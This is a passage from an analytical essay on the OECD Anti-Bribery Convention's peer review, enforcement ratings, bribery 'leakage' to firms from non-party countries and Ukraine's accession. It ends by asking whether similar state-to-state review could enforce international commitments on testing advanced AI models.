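Transparency International's *Exporting Corruption 2022* (2022) tries to measure recent effort instead. It rates 43 parties, along with China, Hong Kong, India and Singapore, on their enforcement between 2018 and 2021. According to Global Trade Review's *Enforcement against cross-border bribery declines further, report finds*, a country earns points for opening investigations, filing charges and concluding cases, and earns the most for a major case with substantial sanctions. Transparency International then compares the score with the country's share of world exports and puts the country in one of four classes, from "active" to "little or no enforcement".

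The number of active enforcers fell from seven in 2018 to four in 2020 and two in 2022. The remaining two, the United States and Switzerland, together accounted for 11.8 per cent of world exports. Britain dropped into the "moderate" class, joining Germany and France, according to Transparency International UK's *Report finds just two of world's 47 biggest exporters actively enforce* (2022).

In 2013 Transparency International reported that its results were basically similar to the OECD's. Since then, Transparency International's figures have shown fewer active enforcers, while the OECD's have shown more parties with at least one sanction. These trends can both be genuine, because more countries have brought a first case while several of the large exporters that used to bring many cases have slowed down.

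The ratings can mislead too. Because they depend on export share, a small exporter can rate well with very few cases, which may be why HSE University's *A report on the implementation of the OECD Antibribery Convention released* lists Latvia in the same class as Germany. Exports to Denmark also count as much as exports to a country where ministers expect a bribe. A government can drop a class when one large settlement leaves the four-year window, even if its prosecutors are working as hard as before.

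Brewster adds that a terrible rating does not prove a breach of the Convention, because the duty to enforce is vague. The ratings can embarrass ministers, but they cannot support a formal complaint.

The American rating is also out of date. In February 2026 Transparency International criticised the United States for freezing and then degrading its enforcement of the FCPA, according to The Independent's *Survey says democracies' anti-corruption efforts are slipping*. Applying the same method to 2025 might leave Switzerland as the only active enforcer.

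### Passing a law and using it

Every party to the Convention now bans foreign bribery, though reviewers still find defects in the laws, as they did in Brazil and Germany. Jongen reports that all 44 countries then in the Working Group had signed and implemented the Convention, but only a handful enforced it.

Political scientists call passing the required laws implementation and enforcing them compliance. Whether bribery then falls is a question of effectiveness, which researchers have to study through the behaviour of firms. The distinction between implementation and compliance matters here because a review could be very good at getting governments to pass laws while having almost no effect on whether they bring cases.

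Brewster explains the gap by comparing the Convention with older trade agreements. A government that promises to cut a tariff only has to stop doing something, and any importer can check the published rate. Anti-corruption treaties, like agreements on competition law and intellectual property, belong to a newer type that obliges governments to police private behaviour and to spend money on it every year.

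The game between two exporting states suggests another reason. Shirking on enforcement was worth 1 to a state, so the expected loss from exposure, *pc*, had to exceed 1 to deter it. An unenforced law costs exporters almost nothing, so refusing to pass it might be worth only 0.1. If *pc* is 0.5, peer review is strong enough to get the law passed but too weak to get it enforced.

### What the delegates said

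Jongen sought the views of people who take part in the reviews. In 2015 she sent a questionnaire to 192 of the 194 delegates and OECD staff who had recently worked in the group, and 74 replied, including 66 delegates. She also interviewed 15 delegates and two staff members between 2014 and 2020.

| Respondents' opinion | Share |
|---|---|
| Without the group, it would be hard to learn what other countries are doing | 84% |
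| The group exerts peer pressure to a large extent or completely | 76% |
| The group exerts public pressure to a large extent or completely | 51% |
| "I feel under pressure" to carry out recommendations | 90% |
| Reports are accurate to a large extent or completely | 72% |

The pressure seems quite unpleasant. In interviews, delegates described tense meetings, and one spoke of "quite a lot of aggression" during the discussion of their country. Another said that delegates sometimes spend longer negotiating the press release than the report itself, which suggests that they fear publicity. However, only half of the respondents thought the group was good at creating it.

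Delegates can struggle to get their governments to act on a review once they return home. About half of them work for justice ministries, public prosecutors or attorneys general. The finance ministry may have to train tax inspectors, and the accounting profession may have to change its rules, but their people were not in Paris and don't feel bound by what was agreed there. When one delegate told the government about a negative report, it "hardly caused a stir". Voters rarely notice foreign bribery either, because the victims live elsewhere, so ministers risk little by ignoring the report.

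In the model, then, *c* varies between officials. Exposure matters a lot to the delegate, who has to face the same colleagues again in three months, and little to the minister who controls the budget for investigators. Repeat evaluations may work partly because they narrow this difference. They take up the time of officials in several departments, including people who would otherwise never have heard of the Working Group. One delegate called such an evaluation the very worst thing that could happen to them, and Jongen found several instances in which the threat of extra measures alone had produced at least minimal efforts.

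Many delegates also want the criticism. They quote the OECD's reports in arguments with less willing ministries, and when a scandal breaks they have a list of reforms ready. One of them told Jongen that all they could do was hope for a large foreign bribery scandal. That fits the increase in German prosecutions after the Siemens case, though Japan has since reformed its law without such a scandal.

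Lack of money is a common excuse for weak enforcement, and sometimes a fair one, since a cross-border investigation can take years. But Jongen points out that the number of investigators is often a political choice. None of the delegates she interviewed said their country's obligations were unclear.

This evidence is about perceptions, and Jongen does not claim to have measured whether reviews cause enforcement. More than 60 per cent of those she contacted did not answer, and people who spend several weeks a year on a committee may well overrate its influence. She also left out ambassadors and did not study ministers, whom the pressure apparently fails to reach. The delegates' doubts are more persuasive than their praise because they had no obvious reason to play down their own work.

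### Whether American cases set off others

If review can't get ministers to enforce their bribery laws, a foreign prosecution might. In *The Long Arm of the Law*, Kaczmarek and Newman (2011) tested whether countries start to enforce their own laws after American authorities act against one of their firms. They compiled FCPA actions against foreign defendants from 1998 to 2008 and the enforcement records of the OECD countries that first signed the Convention. They then used event history analysis to estimate how a country's chance of bringing its first foreign bribery case in a given year varied with its circumstances.

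They found that an American action raised the odds of a first case by a factor of 21. If a country had a 2 per cent chance of bringing its first case in a given year, an American action would raise that to about 30 per cent.

Kaczmarek and Newman suggest that an American case alerts other firms to the risk of punishment, helps prosecutors at home get resources, and gives opposition parties something to attack. Their main examples are Britain after the American case against BAE, and Germany after the American case against the carmaker Daimler.

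Acorn and Allen repeated the test with ten more years of data. They took their enforcement records from the OECD, whereas the earlier study had used Transparency International's unofficial reports. They counted every year in which a country completed a case, not only the first, because a country that has changed its habits should go on prosecuting. They also added a measure of how much each country exports to places with high corruption. American and German prosecutors, for example, may both bring many cases against German companies simply because those companies do so much business where officials take bribes.

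The table gives the factor by which an American action multiplies the odds or rate of a case at home. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

| Test | First case | Later cases |
|---|---|---|
| Kaczmarek and Newman, data to 2008 | 21 | not tested |
| Acorn and Allen, same approach, data to 2018 | 4.5 | not tested |
| With repeat cases included | 2.9 | 1.8* |
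| With exports to corrupt countries added | 1.6* | 1.2* |

With better data, most of the effect disappears, and the rest becomes too uncertain to rely on. Exports to corrupt countries matter much more. When they rise by a factor of 2.7, the rate of enforcement rises by a factor of about 1.7.

This last result may partly reflect the size of the economy. Acorn and Allen measure the total value of risky exports, and they control for income per head but not for economic size. Large countries have more risky exports, and they also have more companies and more prosecutors. The results also do not show that American cases have no influence. The sample contains only 18 first cases, and the range of error around the estimate for them runs from roughly halving the rate to more than quadrupling it.

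The same model includes the Working Group's reviews and is the closest thing to a direct test of them. After a Phase 2 review, countries enforced at about 2.2 times the previous rate, but the margin of error runs from 0.4 to more than 12. For Phase 3, which dealt more directly with enforcement, the estimate is 0.9, or almost no change, with a range from 0.4 to 2.1. These estimates are too imprecise to show either that the reviews increased enforcement or that they had no effect.

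More data may not help much. Every party goes through every phase, so there is no group of similar, unreviewed parties for comparison. The estimates depend entirely on some countries having been reviewed earlier than others. Review could also work through steady pressure over twenty years, as it seems to have done on Japan's legislation, and a before-and-after comparison would miss that.

American cases may have had a clearer influence on legal procedure. *The Rise of Global FCPA Settlements* describes governments that worried about losing control of their largest companies to Washington. Several changed their criminal law so their own prosecutors could take part in American investigations. A country could make such changes and still bring few cases without American help.

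### Tarullo's argument, premise by premise

Daniel Tarullo argued in *The Limits of Institutional Design* (2004) that monitoring could not change the incentives that led governments to tolerate bribery. He was writing five years after the Convention came into force, and this was largely a prediction. In a doctoral dissertation, Lady (2022) similarly argues that the American campaign against foreign bribery is bound to fail because national interests are stronger than the liberal ideas behind it. By contrast, Global Anticorruption Blog's *Expansion of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* calls the treaty far more effective than even its supporters had predicted, and notes that many well-informed people credit the reviews for this.

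The argument depends on enforcement leaving the enforcing country worse off. Stephan (2012), in *Regulatory Competition and Anticorruption Law*, doubts that it does. A company that bribes needs hidden accounts and false invoices, and employees who learn to use them can also steal from the company. One middleman admitted keeping $750,000 that was meant for bribes in Iraq. The company also misleads investors about where its profits come from, and it can hardly sue a bribed official who fails to deliver. If bribery harms the exporter's own economy, a self-interested government should want to stop it whatever its rivals do.

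Stephan admits that parts of this are speculative. He cites the apparent success of American companies before 1998, but there was so little enforcement then that their success is weak evidence. The behaviour of other governments also weakens his argument. If suppressing bribery had obviously benefited a country, Germany and Japan would not have waited to bring their laws into force until the day the Convention bound them.

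Even if a country gains from enforcement, its ministers may not. The political scientists Jo-Anne Gilbert and J. C. Sharman, whose research Jongen cites, found that several governments had resisted complying because they thought that protecting business interests, or appearing to, would win votes. Trudeau, for example, could gain support in Quebec by defending 9,000 jobs at SNC-Lavalin whether or not a conviction would have destroyed them. A policy that raises national income slightly over twenty years gives politicians little reason to forgo that support, so Tarullo's premise still holds, though more for politicians than for countries.

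Another premise is that governments can shirk without the others finding out. The reviews have made this harder. Most of Jongen's respondents said they would struggle to learn about other countries' efforts without the group, and its reports on Japan and Brazil listed allegations that prosecutors had not pursued. Reviewers still miss cases that nobody has reported. But other governments knew about the BAE case and the American order of 2025, so Tarullo would have a stronger argument if he said that knowledge is not enough to make governments enforce.

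Jongen found some evidence that meetings change what delegates want. Members of the group form friendships, come to share expectations about helping each other's investigations, and correct newcomers. They told one set of difficult delegates that things were not done that way. But the delegates may have held these values before they joined, and many are lawyers and prosecutors who presumably already disliked bribery. Even if meetings change delegates, they don't have the same effect on ministers who never attend.

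The case against monitoring is weakest where it assumes that nothing else affects governments' incentives to enforce. Stephan argues that a government gains little by protecting a favoured company that another country can prosecute, and BAE is his main example. French investigators likewise opened an inquiry into the American company Halliburton while its former chief executive was the US vice president, and American regulators then took the matter up. But because foreign prosecution is separate from peer review, these examples support the Convention more than the Working Group.

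It may also help less than the earlier model implied, because the model assumed that a firm escapes foreign prosecution if its own government enforces the law. According to *The Rise of Global FCPA Settlements*, American authorities have generally been unwilling to defer to settlements reached elsewhere, because they feared that firms would look for the most lenient prosecutor. If *s* is the share of the foreign penalty that a firm avoids when its own country acts, the condition for enforcing becomes *pc* + *sqF* > 1. With the earlier figures (*pc* at 0.5, *q* at 0.2 and *F* at 3) and *s* at 0.5, the total is 0.8, so the government still does better by shirking and leaving enforcement to the United States.

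This could explain why American prosecutions punished so many foreign companies without clearly leading to more cases in their home countries. It also means the Justice Department could encourage other prosecutors by leaving cases to those who take them seriously. The guidelines of June 2025 tell American prosecutors to consider whether a foreign authority is willing and able to act, which should raise *s*. But the same policy has reduced the chance that American prosecutors will act themselves. If *s* rises to 1 while *q* falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the total drops to 0.65.

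## Whether companies bribe less, and who wins the contracts

Enforcement figures can't settle whether the Convention has reduced bribery. Companies can go on bribing even when their government prosecutes diligently, and fear of American prosecutors can lead companies to give up bribery even if their own government never prosecutes anyone. Researchers have therefore had to study the companies themselves.

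### Counting a secret crime

Bribery is hard to measure because neither party has any reason to report it. The best-known corruption indexes ask business people and experts how corrupt a country seems to them, which measures its reputation more than anyone's behaviour. Conviction counts are even less suitable. German prosecutors bring far more cases than Japanese ones, so by that measure German exporters would look far more corrupt, and any country that began to enforce its law would seem to be getting worse.

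Some researchers avoid this problem by asking companies about bribery in a way that protects respondents. Others count only the cases that were uncovered outside the company's home country. Economists have also studied exports and investment, which are easier to measure but show bribery only indirectly.

### Foreign companies in Vietnam

The political scientists Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky surveyed foreign companies in Vietnam for *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (2018). Vietnam is outside the Convention, and companies from countries that have joined it deal with the same Vietnamese officials as companies from countries that have not.

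Their method, a list experiment, hides each company's answer about bribery. Suppose a survey splits 1,000 companies at random into two halves. One half sees a list of three innocent things a company might do to get a licence, such as hiring a local lawyer, and reports only how many it did. The other half sees the same list with a fourth item, paying an official. If the averages are 1.60 and 1.85, the extra 0.25 must come from the fourth item, so about 25 per cent of the companies paid. A manager who answers "two" doesn't reveal whether the company paid. Only an answer of "four" shows that it did, so a good list contains innocent items that few companies would combine.

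This protection makes the estimates less precise. If the answers in the example have a standard deviation of 0.9, the 25 per cent estimate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Comparing two groups of companies at two dates takes four such estimates, which doubles the margin to about 22 points, so only large changes in bribery would show up clearly.

Jensen and Malesky compared companies from parties with competitors from non-parties before and after Phase 3 began in 2010. They reasoned that Phase 3, the first round of reviews to concentrate on enforcement, made bribery riskier for companies from parties but not for the others. Bribery fell among companies from parties relative to their competitors. But Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), in *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes*, describe the fall as dramatic and the rise among companies from non-parties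 as equally sharp. The Duke Center for International Development's summary of later research, *Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?*, adds that the rise was large enough to offset the fall. Vietnamese officials may therefore have collected about as much in bribes as before, but from different companies.

It is harder to tell whether peer review caused the change. Britain passed its Bribery Act in 2010, less than two years after Siemens paid record penalties. A German manager in Hanoi therefore had good reason to avoid paying bribes even if the Working Group was not about to review Germany. The study is better evidence that the Convention and the national laws implementing it changed companies' behaviour than that peer review did so alone.

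Companies may also have concealed bribes, despite the list and the survey's anonymity, because they had become more afraid of prosecutors at home. This fear would have grown mainly among companies from countries in the convention, so some of the fall in reported bribery could reflect less honest answers. But it is difficult to see why companies from elsewhere would have started admitting to bribes they had not paid.

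### Why other companies might bribe more

Jensen and Malesky found the rise among outside companies puzzling. Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) proposed in *“Leakage” in International Regulatory Regimes* that competition explains it.

Enforcing the law against some companies can make bribery worthwhile for their rivals. In a hypothetical example, five companies compete for a licence worth $10 million, and each can pay a non-refundable bribe of $2.5 million. If all five pay and have equal chances, each bribe buys a one-in-five chance of winning, worth $2 million on average, which is less than it costs. If two withdraw because their home countries have begun to enforce the law, the chance for each of the others rises to one in three, worth about $3.3 million. The bribe is then worth paying, without any change in what officials demand.

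In the 2021 study's formal model, profits shrink as more companies enter a market, and a company can enter honestly or pay extra up front for a bribe that guarantees access. A treaty raises the expected cost for some companies, which then stay away and leave more profit for the rest. In an extension of the model, companies under the treaty can also hire a local firm to pay the bribe for them.

Chapman and colleagues tested these ideas with the survey behind the Vietnam Provincial Competitiveness Index, which questioned more than 1,500 foreign investors a year from 2010 to 2017. After Phase 3 began, the share of companies and capital entering Vietnam from countries that enforced the Convention fell, while the share from non-parties and parties that enforced it poorly rose. More productive companies bribed less, as the model predicts, since a company that can win fairly has less need to bribe.

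Companies from enforcing countries were also more likely to hide bribes by subcontracting to Vietnamese businesses, which is still a crime under the Convention but much harder to prove. The drop in bribery reported in 2018 among companies from parties could therefore have occurred partly because companies that depended on bribes stopped coming to Vietnam, and partly because others now paid them through subcontractors.

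The 2021 study tested the model mostly by looking for side effects the model predicts. It had no direct measure of how strongly companies competed with one another, and it covered only one country. Its data also begin in the same year as Phase 3, so they include almost no earlier period that could show whether the two groups of investors were already diverging.

### Cases that surfaced abroad

Crippa and colleagues extended the test to 195 countries. They started with 1,445 alleged cases of cross-border bribery between 2000 and 2019 and removed the 787 that first emerged in the company's home country. Authorities in the country where the bribe was paid were the first to act in 307 of the remaining 658 cases, the United States in 231 and other countries in 120.

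A case in this dataset links one company to officials of one country, regardless of the amount paid. Four companies from Italy, the United States, France and Japan bribed Nigerian officials over a gas plant on Bonny Island, which counts as four cases. Years of small payments to customs officers by one company count as one case. The dataset also includes unproven allegations, and only 351 of the 658 cases had ended in a conviction, a settlement or something similar.

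Removing the home country's cases prevents an active prosecutor from making companies look more corrupt, but it may instead make them look less corrupt. Suppose a country's companies are caught bribing ten times a year, and foreign authorities act first in eight cases. If the country's own prosecutors become more active and act first in five of the ten, the foreign count drops from eight to five although nobody has stopped bribing. Crippa and colleagues assume that activity at home is unlikely to affect what other countries discover first, which seems doubtful because prosecutors in several countries often learn of the same scheme.

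The study uses a difference-in-differences design. It compares the change in cases among companies from countries that have entered Phase 3 with the change over the same period among companies from everywhere else, including parties still waiting for their review. Before Phase 3, the two groups' trends did not clearly differ. Afterward the gap widened slowly, and from about the fifth year it was nearly always too large to put down to chance. Six years after a country entered Phase 3, its companies had about one case a year fewer, relative to the other group, than before. These countries had previously averaged 0.74 cases a year, so the estimated relative drop equals 135 per cent of that average.

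Bribery cannot fall by more than 100 per cent, which suggests that some of the change took place in the comparison group. The design can't by itself distinguish a fall in the reviewed countries from a rise in the others. If reviewed countries go from ten cases to six while the others go from ten to fourteen, the gap between the groups changes by eight cases. It also changes by eight if the reviewed countries go from ten to two and the others stay at ten.

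To separate them, Crippa and colleagues measured how much competition each country's exporters face in each foreign market. They multiplied the similarity between two countries' exports by the rival's share of the market's imports. Italian exporters, for instance, face more competition from China than from Germany in the Philippines, because China sells more there. If others bribe because reviewed companies have withdrawn, the gap should widen most where the two groups compete hardest.

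It did. The table gives the estimates as cases per year for every 10,000 pairs of an exporting country and a foreign market. Pairs outside Phase 3 averaged seven.

| Competition from companies outside Phase 3 | Change in the gap | Fewer cases among reviewed companies | More cases among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | −7 | 7 | 0 |
| Middle third | −10 | 7 | 3 |
| Highest third | −20 | 7 | 13 |

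Chance alone would produce a difference this large between the top and bottom rows less than 1 per cent of the time. On these figures, where competition is strongest, leakage is nearly twice as large as the reduction in bribery that caused it.

But only the column for the change in the gap is a direct estimate. The others depend on the assumption that Phase 3 cut bribery by the same seven cases in every kind of market, so that anything beyond seven must be leakage. Suppose Phase 3 instead halved bribery everywhere, and that there had been 14, 20 and 40 cases in the three kinds of market. The falls would be 7, 10 and 20, as in the table, even if nobody else paid more bribes. Markets where Chinese companies are strong could easily have had more bribery to begin with. The study controls for trade and the size of both economies, but those controls don't rule out this explanation.

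There is also little direct evidence about the companies that supposedly took over the bribery. An appendix lists the home countries with at least ten cases, and the only one outside the Convention is China, with 12, compared with 431 for the United States. The appendix describes these as cases discovered abroad, but its figures add up to far more than 658, so they probably include other cases. Chinese companies may be careful, or authorities in the places where they work may seldom investigate them. In either case, the leakage estimate depends on a pattern across thousands of pairs of countries, most of which have no recorded case.

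### How well the studies agree

Crippa and colleagues describe Vietnam as a market where companies from parties and non-parties compete strongly, so its results should resemble those in the bottom row of the table. They roughly do, since in both, companies under review bribed less and others bribed more. In Vietnam the rise was about as large as the fall, while in the global estimate for such markets it was nearly double. Given the margins of error in both methods, this is not a serious conflict. Malesky is an author of all three studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

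They also assume that Phase 3 made prosecution more likely. Crippa and colleagues support this by reporting that parties brought 259 foreign bribery cases in 2005–09 and 641 in 2010–14. But Acorn and Allen found that countries completed cases about as often after their Phase 3 reviews as before, though with a wide margin of error. Both findings could be right if a few active countries, above all the United States, brought most of the additional cases. Companies would then have been responding to a general rise in the risk of prosecution that began at about the same time as Phase 3.

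Crippa and colleagues found no effect when they repeated their analysis with the dates of Phase 2, which supports the view that the Phase 3 reviews made a difference. Their main result also held when they left out cases started by American authorities. When they compared reviewed countries only with parties still waiting for Phase 3, the effect was in the same direction, but there were too few such countries to be confident in it.

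### Exports and investment

None of this research tracks who won individual tenders. The closest evidence is on where companies sell and invest. D'Souza (2009), in *The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention*, compared countries' exports to more and less corrupt markets, using the fact that the exporting countries put the Convention into effect at different times. Crippa and colleagues count this among several studies showing that companies under the Convention did less business in corrupt places.

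The effect of anti-bribery rules on a company's business abroad may depend on how corrupt the host country is. Crippa, in *Do corporate regulations deter or stimulate investment?* (2025), studied 3,871 companies from 2006 to 2011. Those subject to anti-bribery rules were 27 per cent more likely than others to invest in moderately corrupt economies, but 52 per cent less likely to invest in extremely corrupt ones. A law at home may give managers a convincing excuse for refusing to pay bribes. This helps where officials will still deal with the company, but the law keeps the company out where officials insist on payment.

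In *Economic Analysis of OECD Anti-bribery Convention*, Basarik Kasap disputes the common view that the Convention harms exports to corrupt markets, and argues for distinguishing countries that have only ratified it from those that enforce it. The distinction matters for the American complaint that honest companies lose contracts. If enforcement causes the loss, a country that ratifies the Convention but doesn't enforce it gains at the expense of one that does, just as a country outside the treaty would.

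The dates fit poorly with the idea that Phase 3 was the turning point. D'Souza wrote before it began, and most of Crippa's investment data also predate it. Companies seem to have changed where they did business once their countries had laws against foreign bribery, before reviewers concentrated on enforcement. They may have first avoided the riskiest markets and only later stopped paying bribes in the others, but no study has shown this.

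### Ukraine and the other applicants

If companies from countries outside the treaty take over the bribery, the obvious remedy is to bring those countries in. Croatia and Romania joined in 2023, followed by Ukraine. Indonesia, Thailand and Mauritius asked to join in 2025. China and India remain outside. Russia is still a party, though it has been suspended from the Working Group since 2022 except for monitoring.

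Before a country can join the convention, the Working Group assesses its laws and recommends that the OECD's Council invite it. The applicant also reports on whatever still needs fixing. The President of Ukraine's *Ukraine Joins the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* (2025) announced the group's decision on 23 October 2025. According to *Cooperation with the OECD accelerates Ukraine's recovery and integration into the EU*, published by Ukraine's parliament (the Verkhovna Rada), the country was to report in March 2026 on the remaining problems.

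Ukraine joined the Working Group on 10 December 2025, and the OECD expected it to join the Convention early in 2026, according to *Side Event* (2026), an announcement of a meeting on Ukraine's reforms. Parliament approved accession on 10 March, but Ukrainian News reported that the accession law would take effect only together with changes to the criminal code. Parliament did not pass those changes until 10 November. *За підкуп іноземних посадовців відповідатимуть за правилами ОЕСР* (2026), from the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, explains that they bring the definition of a foreign official into line with the treaty and extend penalties to a guilty company's legal successors. They also require people who represent a company to take steps against corruption.

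The delay was useful because Ukraine tied ratification to having an adequate law, whereas Britain ratified in 1998 and then went more than three years without one.

Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said on 4 December 2026 that he had completed the legal process for joining the Convention that day, according to bigmir)net's *Україна приєдналася до Антикорупційної конвенції* (2026). The Convention will bind Ukraine only from the sixtieth day after the country deposits its instrument of accession, the document formally confirming that it is joining. If Sybiha deposited it on 4 December, Ukraine will become the 47th party on 2 February 2027.

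Sybiha said that the OECD's standards would support a transparent reconstruction of Ukraine, the cost of which the World Bank and others had put at $524 billion as of the end of 2024. The Convention can help with this only indirectly, because it obliges Ukraine to punish Ukrainian companies that bribe foreign officials. France and South Korea were already obliged to act if one of their builders bribed a Ukrainian minister, and China still has no such obligation. But Ukraine's anti-corruption investigators and prosecutors expect closer co-operation with their foreign counterparts, which could help in such cases.

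### Whether more members would help

The Duke summary concludes that such treaties should include as many relevant parties as possible and strengthen enforcement among members. Crippa and colleagues also want more countries to join and all members to enforce the rules seriously. They contrast this with the American decision to pause enforcement, which makes American companies more like those from countries outside the treaty.

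By their own measure, however, it matters a great deal which countries join. Suppose China supplies 25 per cent of a market's imports and its exports have a similarity of 0.8 to Italy's. China then contributes 0.2 to the competition that Italian companies face there. A small exporter with 0.5 per cent of those imports and a similarity of 0.5 contributes 0.0025, one eightieth as much. Admitting Mauritius or Ukraine may be worthwhile for other reasons, but it will hardly reduce leakage. Admitting Indonesia and Thailand would reduce it more, and admitting China would reduce it far more than admitting all of them.

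Global Anticorruption Blog discussed the argument against expansion in 2014. If rigorous reviews are the main reason for the Convention's success, a larger treaty with gentler reviews could be less effective. Each new member could hold out for softer wording in a friendly country's report. New members also supply examiners, and an official from a country that has never prosecuted foreign bribery may have little to teach others about it and some reason to be lenient.

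New parties also take up the Working Group's time, because each must go through Phases 1 and 2. Ukraine and the three applicants would need eight additional reviews. Crippa and colleagues count only 41 parties that have reached Phase 3, so the Working Group can have reviewed at most 41 countries in about ten years of Phase 4, or roughly four a year. At that pace, the eight reviews would take up about two years of its already stretched time.

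Russia joined the Convention in 2012 but did not begin Phase 3 until 2022, the year of its suspension. For a decade, the parties therefore included a large exporter that had not undergone the review of enforcement meant to make membership effective. The 2021 study also suggests that membership alone is not enough, since investment in Vietnam shifted towards companies from parties that enforced poorly as well as from non-parties.

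Still, the sceptics' argument is stronger against admitting countries carelessly than against admitting them at all. The Working Group has most influence over a country that is waiting to join, as Ukraine's legislation shows. Indonesia and Thailand are also candidates for OECD membership, which gives them a further reason to meet the group's demands, and it could ask them for effective investigators as well as a law. China is not a candidate, and the OECD has much less to offer it. If the leakage estimates are right, Chinese companies also gain the most from China staying outside the Convention, because every exporter that stops bribing leaves more contracts for them to win.

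## Whether peer review could restrain governments competing over AI

China is outside the Convention, so Chinese companies can win contracts that others lose because they refuse to bribe. A rival's absence could do more damage to an agreement on advanced AI, because governments want the technology for their armed forces as well as their economies. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that these geopolitical benefits may make states unwilling to regulate AI adequately.

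Suppose two governments promise to make their developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to design a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that fails. Both are safer if they keep the promise, but either can gain a lead by secretly breaking it. Exporters' governments faced much the same temptation over bribery. But governments have no comparable history of reviewing one another's control of AI developers, so anything the Convention's record implies for AI is an inference.

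### What governments had agreed by late 2026

On AI, as on bribery, the OECD began with a recommendation, which it adopted in 2019 and revised in 2023 and 2024. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 38 OECD members and eight other countries have accepted it. The recommendation is addressed to governments and has no legal force. The 1994 bribery recommendation led to a treaty in three and a half years, but the AI recommendation had not led to one after seven.

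The OECD also runs a reporting framework for the Hiroshima process, which the G7 countries started in 2023 to agree on good conduct for AI developers. Organisations that build advanced systems can report how they manage risks. The OECD analyses these reports in posts such as *Inside AI risk management* and *Governing agentic AI*, which covers AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The OECD also has an index of countries' progress in carrying out its Recommendation. A poor result might embarrass a government, but its officials don't have to answer questions from their counterparts, as they do in the Working Group.

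The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. Eighteen countries and the European Union had signed it by March 2026, but none had ratified it, according to Golpayegani and colleagues. Under Article 24, each party would report on its progress to a conference of all the parties, with the first report due within two years of joining. This reporting could develop into peer review, but governments need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security.

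On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought political leaders and AI companies together for the Paris Call. In the text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), signatories promise to develop a common way of evaluating "frontier" models, the most capable ones, to publish the results that aren't sensitive, and to share information about serious incidents. Developers agree to support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate". The text covers models and the companies that make them, and does not provide for governments to examine one another.

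The Dutch government listed nine signatory governments, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan. Two weeks later Macron put the number at 18, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). As Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still took part in the discussions. In September President Trump had brought together several technology executives, who signed an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly about self-regulation.

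The most ambitious official text is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Singapore and South Africa, endorsed it in September, as did the president of the European Commission. They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI reaches certain levels of capability. The United States and China did not endorse the text.

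At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Governments could build peer review into such a framework, but the oversight on his published list is of AI models, not governments. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

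| Text | Who makes the commitments | Does one state review another? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation, 2019 | Governments | No, though an OECD index assesses them |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Developers | No |
| Council of Europe treaty, 2024 | Governments | Parties would report to one another once it is in force |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Governments and companies | No |
| Proposed UN framework | Still to be negotiated | Undecided |

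### Proposals to review governments

Ho and colleagues propose an international organisation that would set standards for advanced AI and might monitor whether states comply. The monitoring options they consider range from self-reporting, as under the Paris Agreement on climate change, to inspection of large data centres, modelled on nuclear safeguards. They place bodies that check national regulation between these two, such as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Some of these bodies also check whether states enforce their rules, which makes them the most similar to the Working Group.

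One co-author, Duncan Snidal, had earlier helped to explain the anti-bribery treaty as the product of both values and interests. Others worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that such an organisation would affect. The co-authors acknowledge the obstacles and expect governments to find it harder to agree on more intrusive monitoring.

Their proposal includes a penalty that the Working Group lacks. States could refuse to import AI from countries without the organisation's certificate, much as they close their airspace to flights from countries that fail aviation standards. Macron suggested something similar in November, saying that market access should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call. The Working Group's nearest equivalent is to warn that a country's companies deserve extra scrutiny, which leaves any action to banks and business partners.

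The UN's advisory body on AI listed "reporting and peer review" among the functions in its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. A group of mostly British academics replied in *Responsible AI Governance* (Kiden, Stahl and colleagues, 2024) that legally binding norms should supplement "non-binding nudges". The UN General Assembly has since created a scientific panel to assess evidence about AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where every country can discuss it, but neither has the job of reviewing governments.

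Chinese institutions have taken part in something closer to a review. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by Zeng Yi of Renmin University of China and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, assesses how well 24 countries have prepared for the risks of advanced AI. It uses 22 indicators and public information, and excludes military AI. Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries, or seven at most, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report also calls for coordinated verification, so that safety commitments can be checked, compared and tracked over time. But the assessment is explicitly not meant to judge or rank any country, and no government is bound to respond.

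A year earlier, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by much the same group, argued for a system centred on the UN and noted China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. It also criticised countries that use export controls to seek an advantage in AI. China may therefore accept some international scrutiny but reject a club designed by its rivals, which is roughly how it would see the OECD.

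### Detection, speed and repair

Foreign bribery involves at least two countries, so many people are in a position to expose it. A losing bidder may complain, a tax inspector may question an invoice, and police in the buying country may arrest the official who took the bribe. But an AI developer can skip a safety test without anyone outside one building being involved, so a foreign reviewer may never hear of it.

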